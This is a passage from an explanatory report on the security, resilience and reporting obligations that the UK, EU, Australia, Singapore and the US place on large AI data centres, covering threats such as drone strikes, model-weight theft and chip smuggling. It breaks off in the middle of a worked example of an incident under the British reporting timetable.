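# Security and national-interest obligations for large AI data centres

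## Why do governments treat large AI data centres as a security matter?

An AI data centre is a building or campus whose computers mainly train or run artificial intelligence models. Many countries now class data centres as critical infrastructure, meaning assets whose failure would seriously harm the country, according to a legal overview on Mondaq, a website that carries articles on law and regulation. Governments increasingly want the large ones to meet security standards, share information with the state and serve some national purpose. The phrase "national security" covers different reasons for these demands, and a measure that addresses one may not address another. For example, a backup generator keeps a data centre running through a power cut but does not stop an employee from copying a model onto a portable drive.

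### What is inside, and who controls it

The core of the building is the data hall, a room filled with racks of servers. In an AI data centre, most servers carry accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Fast network links join thousands of accelerators so they can work on a single model together. Electrical equipment, batteries, generators and cooling plant surround the hall.

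This supporting equipment has its own weak points. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of threats to American AI infrastructure by the think tank American Security Project, warns that cooling controllers, power distribution units and fire-suppression controls come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. If the cooling fails, the hall may have to shut down, and the heat can destroy hardware.

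Up to five parties have a stake in one site. The owner holds the building, and the operator runs it. Tenants place their own equipment there or rent computing. The model developer, often a tenant, trains or runs AI models on the machines, and a chip supplier such as Nvidia provides the accelerators. How these roles fall depends on the type of site:

- At a **hyperscale** site, a very large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft typically runs both the building and the servers, and either rents out the computing or uses it for its own models.
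- At a **co-location** site, the operator supplies space, power, cooling and guards, and several tenants bring their own servers.
- A **neocloud** is a cloud company whose main business is renting out accelerators. It often installs them in a building that belongs to somebody else.

An AI developer may rent chips from a neocloud, which leases a hall from a co-location operator, which leases the building from an investment fund. All four have some influence over security, but none controls all of it. *Data Centre Security*, 2022 guidance written by Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) with the National Cyber Security Centre, makes the operator responsible for the perimeter, the building and the data hall, while customers may add further layers. It also recommends that operators strictly limit access to the "meet-me room", where the networks of different telecoms companies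 and customers connect. A person inside that room can reach the cables of many organisations at once.

Security rules for co-location data centres are hard to write because control is split between the operator and its tenants. The operator can control physical access but usually cannot see what its tenants compute. A developer renting space knows which disks hold its model but may have no say over who can get near them. The Mondaq overview notes that where the law places resilience and reporting obligations on operators, they cannot pass those obligations on to their tenants.

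### How many chips is a megawatt?

Laws and policies usually measure a data centre by its electrical capacity rather than its chips. The most useful figure is the IT load, which is the power, in megawatts (MW), that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

A rough conversion starts from the rated power of a server. Nvidia's DGX B200, which holds eight accelerators, draws at most about 14.3 kilowatts (kW). That comes to roughly 1.8 kW per accelerator, counting its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. One megawatt is 1,000 kW, enough for 69 such servers, or about 550 accelerators. Network switches and storage need some of that power too, so 500 is a safer round number. On that basis:

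| IT load | Accelerators, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 MW | 500 |
| 10 MW | 5,000 |
| 100 MW | 50,000 |

The result is nearly the same for Nvidia's larger GB200 system, which packs 72 accelerators into one rack and draws around 120 kW. The conversion will change, because newer accelerators tend to draw more power each and do much more work per watt. If a legal threshold is fixed in megawatts, the computing power of a site at that threshold will therefore grow over time.

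Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing, ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. If that figure covers the whole facility and a fifth of the power goes to cooling and other overheads, the site could support a little under 400,000 B200-class accelerators.

### Keeping services running

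Governments want to protect five things in large AI data centres: continuity of service, sensitive data, model weights, control over who uses the chips, and the country's own access to computing. Continuity is the oldest concern, because banks, hospitals and ministries depended on data centres long before anyone trained large models in them. The American Security Project uses the phrase "continuity of compute" for the AI version of this concern, which is that agencies and utilities that hand work to AI systems need the machines running those systems to stay on.

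The clearest case comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS confirmed direct strikes on two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damage to infrastructure at a third, in Bahrain, from a strike nearby. Other accounts often describe all three sites as struck. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

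AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over its work. But all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, and the strikes knocked out two of the three in the UAE on the same day. Several large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing platform Careem reported disruption.

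Bahrain fared worse. Amazon confirmed another disruption there after new drone activity later in March, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*, which relied on Reuters. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) recounts that a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. On 15 September AWS acknowledged that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere by then, many using backups. The damaged services were still down in late October, and AWS had promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

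These were general cloud sites, and AWS has not described them as mainly AI data centres, but AI data centres are physically vulnerable in the same way. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but are useless against a missile. An operator can keep copies of data far away and hold spare capacity, but air defence is the state's job. Some governments also require sensitive data to stay within their borders, which rules out the kind of foreign copy that would have saved the data in Bahrain.

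Attackers can also stop a data centre by disrupting the power and water systems it depends on. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, with the aim of disrupting them in a conflict over Taiwan. The American Security Project warns that an attacker who controlled a data centre's workloads could also threaten the surrounding grid by making the site's demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW. It is hard to know how often anyone attempts such attacks on data centres, because the United States has no general requirement to report physical intrusions and operators rarely report them.

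### Data, models and chips

A foreign state may be able to obtain sensitive data from a data centre by ordering the company to hand it over. NPSA warns that some governments, such as China's and Russia's, may mandate access to data held in their countries, which limits customers' control over their data and the assurances operators can give. This warning is about legal powers and does not record a particular seizure, but it explains why governments ask where a data centre is and who owns it, as well as how secure the site is. In 2022 NPSA also judged that attackers were more likely to target data than to try to disable a site. That may still be true for countries at peace, but it looks dated in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

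**Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In early March 2023, about a week after the American company Meta began sharing a model called LLaMA with approved researchers, someone posted its weights on a public forum for anyone to download. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 130 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The leak shows why weights worry governments. The owner still has its own copy after a theft, so it may not notice, and nobody can recall the stolen copy. LLaMA leaked through people who had been allowed to use it, so the leak is not evidence that data centres are easy to steal from.

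An insider at a data centre could attempt the same thing with a far more capable model. American Security Project notes that no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, although sites that host federal systems face stricter terms. The protection a site needs depends on who might try to steal from it, and the research organisation RAND defines security levels for thieves ranging from amateurs to the most capable states.

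**Control over who uses the chips** matters most to the United States, whose companies design the leading accelerators and whose government restricts their sale to China. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to unlawfully export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia accelerators. Customers can also use such chips without smuggling them, by renting them over the internet from a data centre in a country that may lawfully own them. Export restrictions therefore tend to lead to rules about who data centres can serve.

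The United States weighs money and diplomacy as well as security when it controls chip exports. Under President Biden, it planned to require licences for chip sales to a broad range of countries. The Trump administration dropped that approach and licensed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Mondaq overview.

### A country's own access to computing

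AI has changed the last of the five interests the most. A state that expects its economy, its public services and perhaps its army to rely on AI wants to be sure it will still have computers to run that AI if a foreign supplier withdraws or an enemy attacks.

Ukrainian strikes on Russia in October 2026 showed how exposed such a supply can be. Within a few days, drones hit three data centres of Yandex, the country's leading internet and AI company: at Sasovo in the Ryazan region on the night of 7–8 October, in the Kaluga region on 9 October and in Vladimir over the following weekend. Yandex said the third site had shut down completely (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, confirmed the Kaluga strike and called it a tit-for-tat response, since Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres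 for weeks (*Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026).

The sites hit that month, including at least one belonging to the bank Sber, held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By 10 November Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data, but the rest was permanently lost. Full repairs could take up to six months. Russia was already short of chips and electricity for AI.

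The effect of the strikes on Russian AI remains unclear. In 2021 Yandex said that Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers it uses to train its models, and it has declined to say whether the attack damaged them. Such damage would be harder to recover from than a website outage. Customers can move a website to another provider in an afternoon, but a country that cannot freely buy accelerators has no quick way to replace a training cluster.

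Governments have begun to respond by moving or spreading out their computing. Ukraine's digital minister said in September that the country was putting digital infrastructure underground. As of late October, the UAE was still considering whether to spread a planned 5,000 MW AI campus across the country. Dispersal costs more and works against the purpose of such campuses, which is to have many chips close together.

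### Duties, conditions and expectations

Governments pursue these interests with instruments of very different strength, and news reports often call all of them "requirements". Three words keep them apart.

A **duty** is a legal requirement, and an operator that ignores it faces a penalty or an order. For example, NIS2, the European Union's directive on cyber security in critical sectors, requires data centre operators to register with a national authority and manage their cyber risks. Operators that don't comply can be fined heavily.

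A **condition** is a requirement that a company must meet to receive a benefit. For example, FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for cloud services, sets physical security requirements for commercial sites that host federal AI systems. A company that does not want federal business can ignore FedRAMP without breaking any law.

An **expectation** is a request a government makes in a policy document that has no legal force of its own. Australia published its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* on 23 March 2026. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney observed that their effect would depend on implementation and on whether the states and territories aligned their own processes with them.

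An instrument can move from one class to another without a change in its wording. Once a company signs a lease or contract that contains a condition, the other party can enforce that condition. If officials use an expectation to decide which applications to process first, a developer in a hurry will treat it as a condition.

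## What does the law require operators to do to keep a data centre secure and running?

Most legal duties on data centre operators concern continuity of service and come from general laws on critical infrastructure and cyber security rather than laws about AI. The laws differ most in the criteria that determine which sites they cover. The British Bill and Singapore's new law mostly use electrical capacity. The European Union uses type of service and company size, while Australia uses who the customers are and what data they hand over. The United States has no general law of this kind.

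### The United Kingdom's Bill

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside water, energy and the emergency services. The designation did not create any duties. According to the government's policy paper *Data centres*, last updated in March 2026, the sector still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience.

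The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would create some legal requirements for keeping data centres secure and running, by adding them to 2018 regulations that already cover energy, transport, water and health. The Bill was not yet law at the end of November 2026. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, its official page. The House of Lords then amended it. On 24 November MPs voted by 260 to 98 to reject one of the Lords' changes, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a record of the vote. The Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications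 challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, the data centre provisions will take effect only when ministers make secondary legislation (detailed rules issued under an Act).

The government's main example of the problem is the failure of two data centres serving a National Health Service trust during a heatwave in July 2022, which did not involve a hacker. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust spent £1.4 million on technology it had not planned to buy. The market is also concentrated, with ten operators earning 80% of the industry's revenue and controlling two-thirds of its live capacity.

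The Bill would cover any data centre with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW. The threshold would be 10 MW for an "enterprise" site, which its owner runs solely for its own IT needs. A 1 MW AI installation is small, so almost any commercial AI data centre would be covered. Foreign operators would have the same duties as British ones if they provide the service in the UK, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Ministers could change the thresholds later.

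Enterprise sites presumably have a higher threshold because only the owner loses its computing when one fails, though that owner may be a bank with millions of customers. In August 2026 Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would extend the rules to a site of any size if Ofcom, the communications regulator, considered an incident there likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

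The rules would also cover government data centres, except for services that the intelligence agencies provide or that handle secret or top secret data for the government. Ofcom would therefore have no role at the sites that hold the state's most sensitive data.

An operator above the threshold would have to give Ofcom its details within three months of being designated. It would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems its service relies on and to limit the effect of incidents. It would also have to report significant incidents, with a first notice due within 24 hours.

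Ministers will set out the required measures in secondary legislation rather than in the Bill itself, and a statutory code of practice will add detail. Until then nobody can tell whether an operator must, for example, vet its staff or keep a certain number of days of generator fuel. The government gave some idea of how broad it intends the duties to be in a committee debate in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). An opposition MP wanted to name one particular type of risk in the clause on digital service providers. The minister declined, saying that companies must take an "all-hazards" approach covering cyber security, physical security and operational resilience. That clause does not cover data centre operators, but the duty on them is just as general.

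This approach lets the rules keep up with technology, but Parliament is voting on them without being able to judge how strict they will be. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that the Bill falls short of introducing the security standards the country needs. It urged ministers to widen the scope of regulation and make sure that regulators have the resources to enforce it, as Martin reported in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). The voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 also encourages higher standards by offering "strategic" sites help with grid connections if they exceed baseline cyber standards and pass four other tests, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026).

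Ofcom could demand information, inspect sites, interview staff and enter premises. If an operator failed to comply, Ofcom could direct it to take interim security measures and could fine it, with daily fines for a continuing breach. As introduced, the Bill capped fines for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for lesser breaches at £10 million or 2%.

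Microsoft objects that the Bill could regulate the same operations twice. If a company runs a data centre solely to deliver its own cloud service, the Information Commissioner could regulate it as a cloud provider and Ofcom could regulate it as a data centre operator. Mondaq reports that Microsoft has called for the Bill to exclude data centres that serve as infrastructure for other regulated digital services.

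The objection is reasonable about paperwork, since one power failure could lead to two reports and two investigations. But a complete exclusion would take some of the largest buildings in the country off Ofcom's list, and a regulator that mainly deals with data protection would have to oversee their generators and cooling. It would be simpler to let one report satisfy both regulators, which is close to what Singapore plans.

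Operators may also be banned in future from paying ransoms to hackers. In late 2026 the government announced that it would impose such a ban on providers of critical national infrastructure. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, gives power stations and transport hubs as examples. It does not mention data centres, but their designation as critical national infrastructure in 2024 suggests that the ban would apply to them.

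### Ministerial directions and the "kill switch"

The Bill would also let ministers give binding directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. The government tabled amendments to these powers in August 2026. They could go as far as banning operators of essential services from buying from a risky supplier, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). As introduced, the Bill set a higher maximum fine for disobeying a direction, at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover.

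Parliament may not see every direction. In February the minister told MPs that Parliament would have some mechanism for scrutinising even redacted directions. But according to a letter of 19 February, which an MP raised in a debate published as TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, except where national security prevented this. The public might therefore never learn that an operator had received a direction.

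In the Commons, the MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models. His text, in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), sets two conditions for an emergency. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise, and that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused or contributed to it. The AI need not have acted on its own, so the definition would also cover a person using a model to carry out an attack.

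In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment, which became known as the "kill switch". By September, peers were urging the government to take emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted by Mondaq.

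The reply is partly right. A switch in a British data centre could not stop a model running abroad, and many British companies and public services use such models. Cutting the power to a co-location site would also shut down every other tenant's machines, perhaps including those of a hospital with no connection to the model. But neither point rules out a narrower power to stop one harmful system running in Britain. The government's power of direction may already cover that case where national security is at stake. If it does, the amendment would mainly have added a clearer trigger and a public debate about when to use the power.

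In October the government focused on learning from incidents. On 12 October it announced that it would explore strengthening parts of the Bill against AI risks and look at how companies could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would lead to further secondary legislation and consultation with industry.

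### The European Union's two directives

Britain added data centres to its Bill partly to match the EU's 2022 NIS2 directive, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. EU member states must write the directive into their own law, which operators must then obey. The deadline was 17 October 2024, and some countries missed it by a long way.

France is one of them. Its National Assembly passed the law that implements NIS2 at first reading on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). A joint committee of the Assembly and the Senate still had to consider the text, and the French cyber security agency, ANSSI, will phase in its inspections over two years. Data centre operators in France therefore did not yet face the fines that NIS2 requires, more than two years after the deadline.

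NIS2 applies to providers of "data centre services" regardless of electrical capacity. The term covers buildings for housing and running IT equipment, together with their power and environmental controls. The provider must be at least medium-sized, meaning it has 50 or more staff, or a turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. The directive's preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so even a very large one can fall outside the category if its owner sells no data centre services.

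Providers must manage risks in ten areas, including business continuity, supply chains, access control and incident handling. As in Britain, the rules take an all-hazards approach and cover the systems' physical environment. An EU implementing regulation of October 2024 sets technical requirements for data centre and cloud providers, among others, while British operators are still waiting for requirements this specific. The regulation covers backup for power and other utilities, physical access to the site, and background checks for staff whose roles call for them.

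NIS2 also requires a company's management to approve and oversee its security measures, and national law must allow for managers to be held liable if the company breaks the rules. A data centre provider is supervised by the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment, even if its buildings are elsewhere in the EU. The authority may inspect larger providers, which count as "essential" entities, at any time. It needs some sign of a breach before inspecting the rest, which are called "important" entities. ChannelNews reports that the French text sets maximum fines of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher.

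The second directive, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, was adopted on the same day as NIS2 and concerns physical threats such as natural disasters, terrorism and sabotage. It requires each member state to identify the companies whose services are vital, and it lists digital infrastructure, including data centre providers, among its sectors. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these companies.

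However, most of the directive does not apply to those data centres. Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, along with banking and financial market infrastructure, from the chapters on risk assessments, resilience measures and enforcement. Identification mainly means that a data centre provider automatically becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size. Legislators wanted to avoid giving these sectors two overlapping sets of duties, the same kind of overlap that Microsoft complains about in the British Bill. The physical protection of European data centres therefore depends on the all-hazards wording of NIS2, a cyber security law, unless a member state adds duties of its own.

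### Australia's test of whose data is inside

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has applied to data centres since amendments in 2021. It sets no megawatt threshold. A site is a "critical data storage or processing asset" if the provider uses it wholly or primarily to serve one of two kinds of customer on a commercial basis, and knows that it does.

The first kind of customer is a federal, state or territory government body. The second is a company responsible for some other critical infrastructure asset, such as a port, a power grid or a large bank. For the second, the service must also involve "business critical data", which includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to operate the critical asset. Companies that hand over such data must tell their provider, since the provider may not otherwise know it has the data.

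This is a sensible way to find the sites whose failure would hurt other services. A small hall that hosts a state's health records can be critical when a much larger one that stores holiday videos is not. The weakness is that a site's status depends on its customers, so an operator could move in or out of the regime by winning or losing one large contract.

The operator of a critical asset must give the government details of its ownership and operation for a non-public register, and must report cyber incidents. It must also adopt a written risk management programme that covers hazards from cyber attacks, staff with access to critical parts of the site, suppliers, and physical or natural threats. The operator must minimise or eliminate the material risks "so far as it is reasonably practicable", and its board must approve an annual report on the programme. The Department of Home Affairs supervises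 the regime and can seek civil penalties in court. Since amendments in late 2024, it can also order an operator to fix a seriously deficient programme.

The Act also contains "government assistance" powers for serious incidents. The Home Affairs minister may authorise them if an incident affects a critical infrastructure asset and there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. No other regulatory system may be able to deal with the incident effectively. The powers increase in strength:

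1. The government can order a company to hand over information.
2. It can order the company to do something, or to stop doing it. Disobeying this kind of order is a crime that carries up to two years in prison.
3. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, can step in and work on the company's computers itself.

The government can use the third power only if the prime minister and the defence minister agree and the company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident. This power still covers only cyber incidents, but since 2024 the other two have covered all hazards, including floods and physical attacks.

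The orders can go to any company in a critical infrastructure sector, even if the site that receives one is not itself critical. If an AI system running in an ordinary commercial data centre were attacking a power company, the wording of the Act would allow the minister to order the data centre's operator to disconnect the system. Since 2021, then, Australia appears to have had much of what Lord Clement-Jones wanted, as part of a general emergency power that does not mention AI.

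### Singapore's two licences

Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill and amendments to the Cybersecurity Act on 7 October 2026. The country has about 70 data centres with a combined capacity of over 1,600 MW. About two-thirds of them cross the Bill's main thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*.

Under the Bill, a data centre needs a foundational digital infrastructure licence if its computing equipment requires at least 10 MW. A cloud provider needs one if its revenue from users in Singapore has averaged more than S$100 million a year over three years. Licence holders must protect the physical and cyber security of their services, prepare plans for business continuity and disaster recovery, and report certain incidents. The government was still working out the details when the Bill passed and will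 put them in regulations and codes of practice.

The other licence, the data centre licence, applies from 3 MW and concerns energy. Its holders must meet a limit on power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The best possible ratio is 1. The government had not yet set the limit, but it required the proposals it selected in August 2026 to meet a ratio of 1.25. At that ratio, a site whose computing equipment draws 100 MW draws 125 MW in total.

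The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) will issue the licences and enforce their terms. It can fine a company that fails to meet the cyber security and business continuity requirements up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Britain's maximum is 4%, but of worldwide turnover. For a cloud company that earns 2% of its revenue in Singapore, the Singaporean maximum would be 0.2% of worldwide turnover. A purely local operator would face a higher maximum in Singapore than in Britain.

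The amended Cybersecurity Act will require most major data centres to report cyber incidents much as operators of the country's critical information infrastructure already do. Many companies will therefore come under both laws. Where the two sets of reporting requirements are similar, operators will deal mainly with IMDA, which will pass the information to the Cyber Security Agency.

The most unusual part of the Bill lets the government write operators' economic promises into their licences. Land and power are scarce in Singapore, and the government awards new data centre capacity to selected operators, which compete for it partly by promising investment, jobs and research. Once a promise is in the licence, the operator must keep it for as long as the licence lasts, and may face enforcement action if it doesn't. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who led the debate, argued that capacity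 should "deliver the value that was promised".

All the MPs supported the Bill, but several worried about its cost. Some asked whether it would drive investment to neighbouring countries, and others asked whether older data centres would get help to upgrade. Tan accepted that the energy requirements would be harder for older sites to meet and said the government would work with operators that needed time.

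### The United States' missing statute

The United States has no law that sets general security or resilience duties for data centres. Some operators have duties because of their customers. For instance, federal banking regulators can examine companies that process data for banks. A site that serves only private AI developers has no comparable supervisor.

The closest thing to a national framework is National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden signed on 30 April 2024. Think tanks have disagreed about whether it covers data centres. It names sixteen critical infrastructure sectors and puts one or two federal agencies in charge of each. The sectors include information technology and communications, but not data centres. However, the memorandum defines critical infrastructure by how badly its loss would harm the country, not by type of building. The most accurate reading is that data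 centres are not a designated sector, but an important data centre can still count as critical infrastructure.

The memorandum imposes no obligations on data centre operators and gives agencies no new powers over private companies. It is a set of instructions from the president to federal agencies, directing them to assess risks, share information and use their existing legal powers to set minimum security requirements. It also requires the Department of Homeland Security to keep a non-public list of "systemically important entities", whose failure would cause especially wide damage. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of federal critical infrastructure policy that included the memorandum.

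### Three sites under three laws

Three hypothetical sites show how much the choice of test matters: a 5 MW co-location site, an 8 MW site that a retailer runs for its own use, and a 100 MW site that an AI developer uses only to train its own models.

| Site | UK Bill | Australian Act | Singapore's Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW co-location | Covered | Depends on the customers | Energy licence only |
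| 8 MW in-house | Not covered | Not covered in most cases | Energy licence only |
| 100 MW training | Covered | Not covered in most cases | Both licences |

The co-location site is well above Britain's 1 MW threshold but too small to need Singapore's security licence. In Australia, the operator has to check who its tenants are, because the site is critical if it mainly serves government departments but not if it mainly serves video game companies.

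The retailer's site is under Britain's 10 MW threshold for enterprise sites. It is also outside the Australian category, because the retailer sells no data services. However, since 2024 a system that stores business critical data can count as part of another critical asset that the same company runs, so a data centre owned by a hospital or a large supermarket chain might come under the Australian Act. In Singapore the site would need the energy licence, since The Straits Times describes no separate threshold for in-house sites.

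The Australian Act usually doesn't cover the training site, even though it is by far the largest of the three, because the Act covers only services that a provider sells to somebody else and the developer uses the site itself. Renting the site from a neocloud would not normally change this. The neocloud would be selling a data processing service, but its customer would be a private AI company, which is not a government body and in most cases is not responsible for critical infrastructure. NIS2 treats the developer's own site in much the same way, because it excludes in-house data centres.

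The Australian result could change if the customer were a large cloud company that already runs critical data centres for the government. Such a company is responsible for critical infrastructure, and training data often includes personal information about more than 20,000 people. On a literal reading of the law, a site that trained models for that company could be critical because of the training data. Legislators probably did not intend this.

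Leaving training sites out of continuity laws makes some sense. If a training site loses power for a day, the developer loses a day of training, but no hospital or bank goes offline. The site needs protection because a foreign state might steal or tamper with the model inside, and laws that cover sites based on whether customers depend on them are badly suited to identifying that risk.

The British and Singaporean rules do cover the site, because their thresholds are set in megawatts, but their duties may not cover the model either. The British duty applies to the systems the data centre service relies on, such as cooling, power and door controls. Strong door controls help protect everything in the building. But if the developer rents the hall, the servers that hold the model weights belong to the developer, and developing AI models does not by itself make a company subject to the Bill.

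Australia's government could regulate a training site as critical infrastructure without changing the law. The Home Affairs minister can privately declare an asset critical infrastructure if it relates to a critical infrastructure sector, it is important enough to the country's stability, defence or security, and announcing its status would create a risk. A 100 MW training site could plausibly meet those tests, although a developer that sells no data service might dispute that its site relates to the data storage or processing sector. Because these declarations are secret, outsiders could not tell whether the minister had made one.

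## What must operators and governments tell each other?

An operator that finds a strange login on its cooling controls cannot tell whether other companies have found the same one. The government can tell only if they all report it. *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023), a public consultation by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed poor information-sharing as a risk alongside cyber attacks and extreme weather. It also argued that a serious failure could harm the country far more than it harmed the operator, so commercial motives alone would not produce enough security.

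Most existing reporting rules, in Britain and elsewhere, concern incidents. Governments have much less often asked operators what computing their data centres contain, and have made them few firm promises in return.

### Incident reports

| Law | What operators report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Bill | Incidents that had, or could have had, a significant impact | Ofcom, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 | Not yet law at the end of November 2026 |
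| NIS2 (EU) | Significant incidents | National authority or cyber response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | In force where countries have written it into their own law |
| Australian Act | Cyber incidents affecting a critical asset | Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | In force |
| Singapore's amended Cybersecurity Act | Cyber incidents | Mainly IMDA, the licensing authority | Two hours under the existing rule for critical information infrastructure | Passed on 7 October 2026 |
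| US Act of 2022 | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Detailed rule not final at the start of 2026 |

The two-hour deadline may not carry over to Singapore's data centres, since The Straits Times describes their reporting requirements only as similar.

In the United States, nobody has to report under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

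The laws differ more in what counts as an incident than in their deadlines. The British Bill and NIS2 cover a serious cooling failure even if no hacker is involved, while the Australian and American Acts cover only cyber incidents. An outage like the one that hit the London hospitals in the 2022 heatwave would therefore require a report in Britain or the Netherlands but not in Australia.

The British Bill is unusual in making data centre operators report near misses. Operators in other sectors must report an incident only if it has affected or is affecting their systems and its impact is, or is likely to be, significant. Data centre operators must also report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. The UK government argues that this will help it detect risks early. Under NIS2, reporting near misses is voluntary.

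Ministers have not yet defined "significant", and plan to do so in secondary legislation after consulting the industry. A backup generator that fails a routine test could have had a significant impact if the grid had failed the same day, so if the threshold is low, Ofcom will receive many reports of such failures. If it stays vague, cautious operators will report everything and others very little.

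Under the EU's 2024 implementing regulation, a data centre provider must report a complete outage of any length, limited service for more than an hour, a suspected malicious compromise of data, or a compromise of physical access to the site. Some other digital services must report an outage only once it has lasted 20 or 30 minutes, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). In the Netherlands, where the law implementing NIS2 took effect on 15 August 2026, all these reports go to the National Cyber Security Centre, which informs each sector's regulator.

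A company in the EU may have to report one incident under several laws. The European Commission proposed a single EU portal for such reports. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, backed a separate entry point in each country instead, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament settles its position.

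Britain also plans to make medium and large private businesses report ransomware attacks. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reported that the government announced the plan on 3 December 2026 and intended to give more detail later that month. The requirement could apply to an AI developer that rents a data hall and is not covered by the Bill. But a foreign state that steals model weights has no reason to demand a ransom, so the requirement would not reveal that theft.

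### One intrusion under the British timetable

Suppose that at 9 am on a Monday, an engineer at a British co-location site discovers that an intruder has had access to the cooling controls for a month. Nothing has failed, but the intruder could have shut down the cooling.

Security agencies call this "pre-positioning". Companies under the existing 2018 regulations do not have to report it until it disrupts their service, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025). Under the Bill, the data centre operator would have to act as follows:

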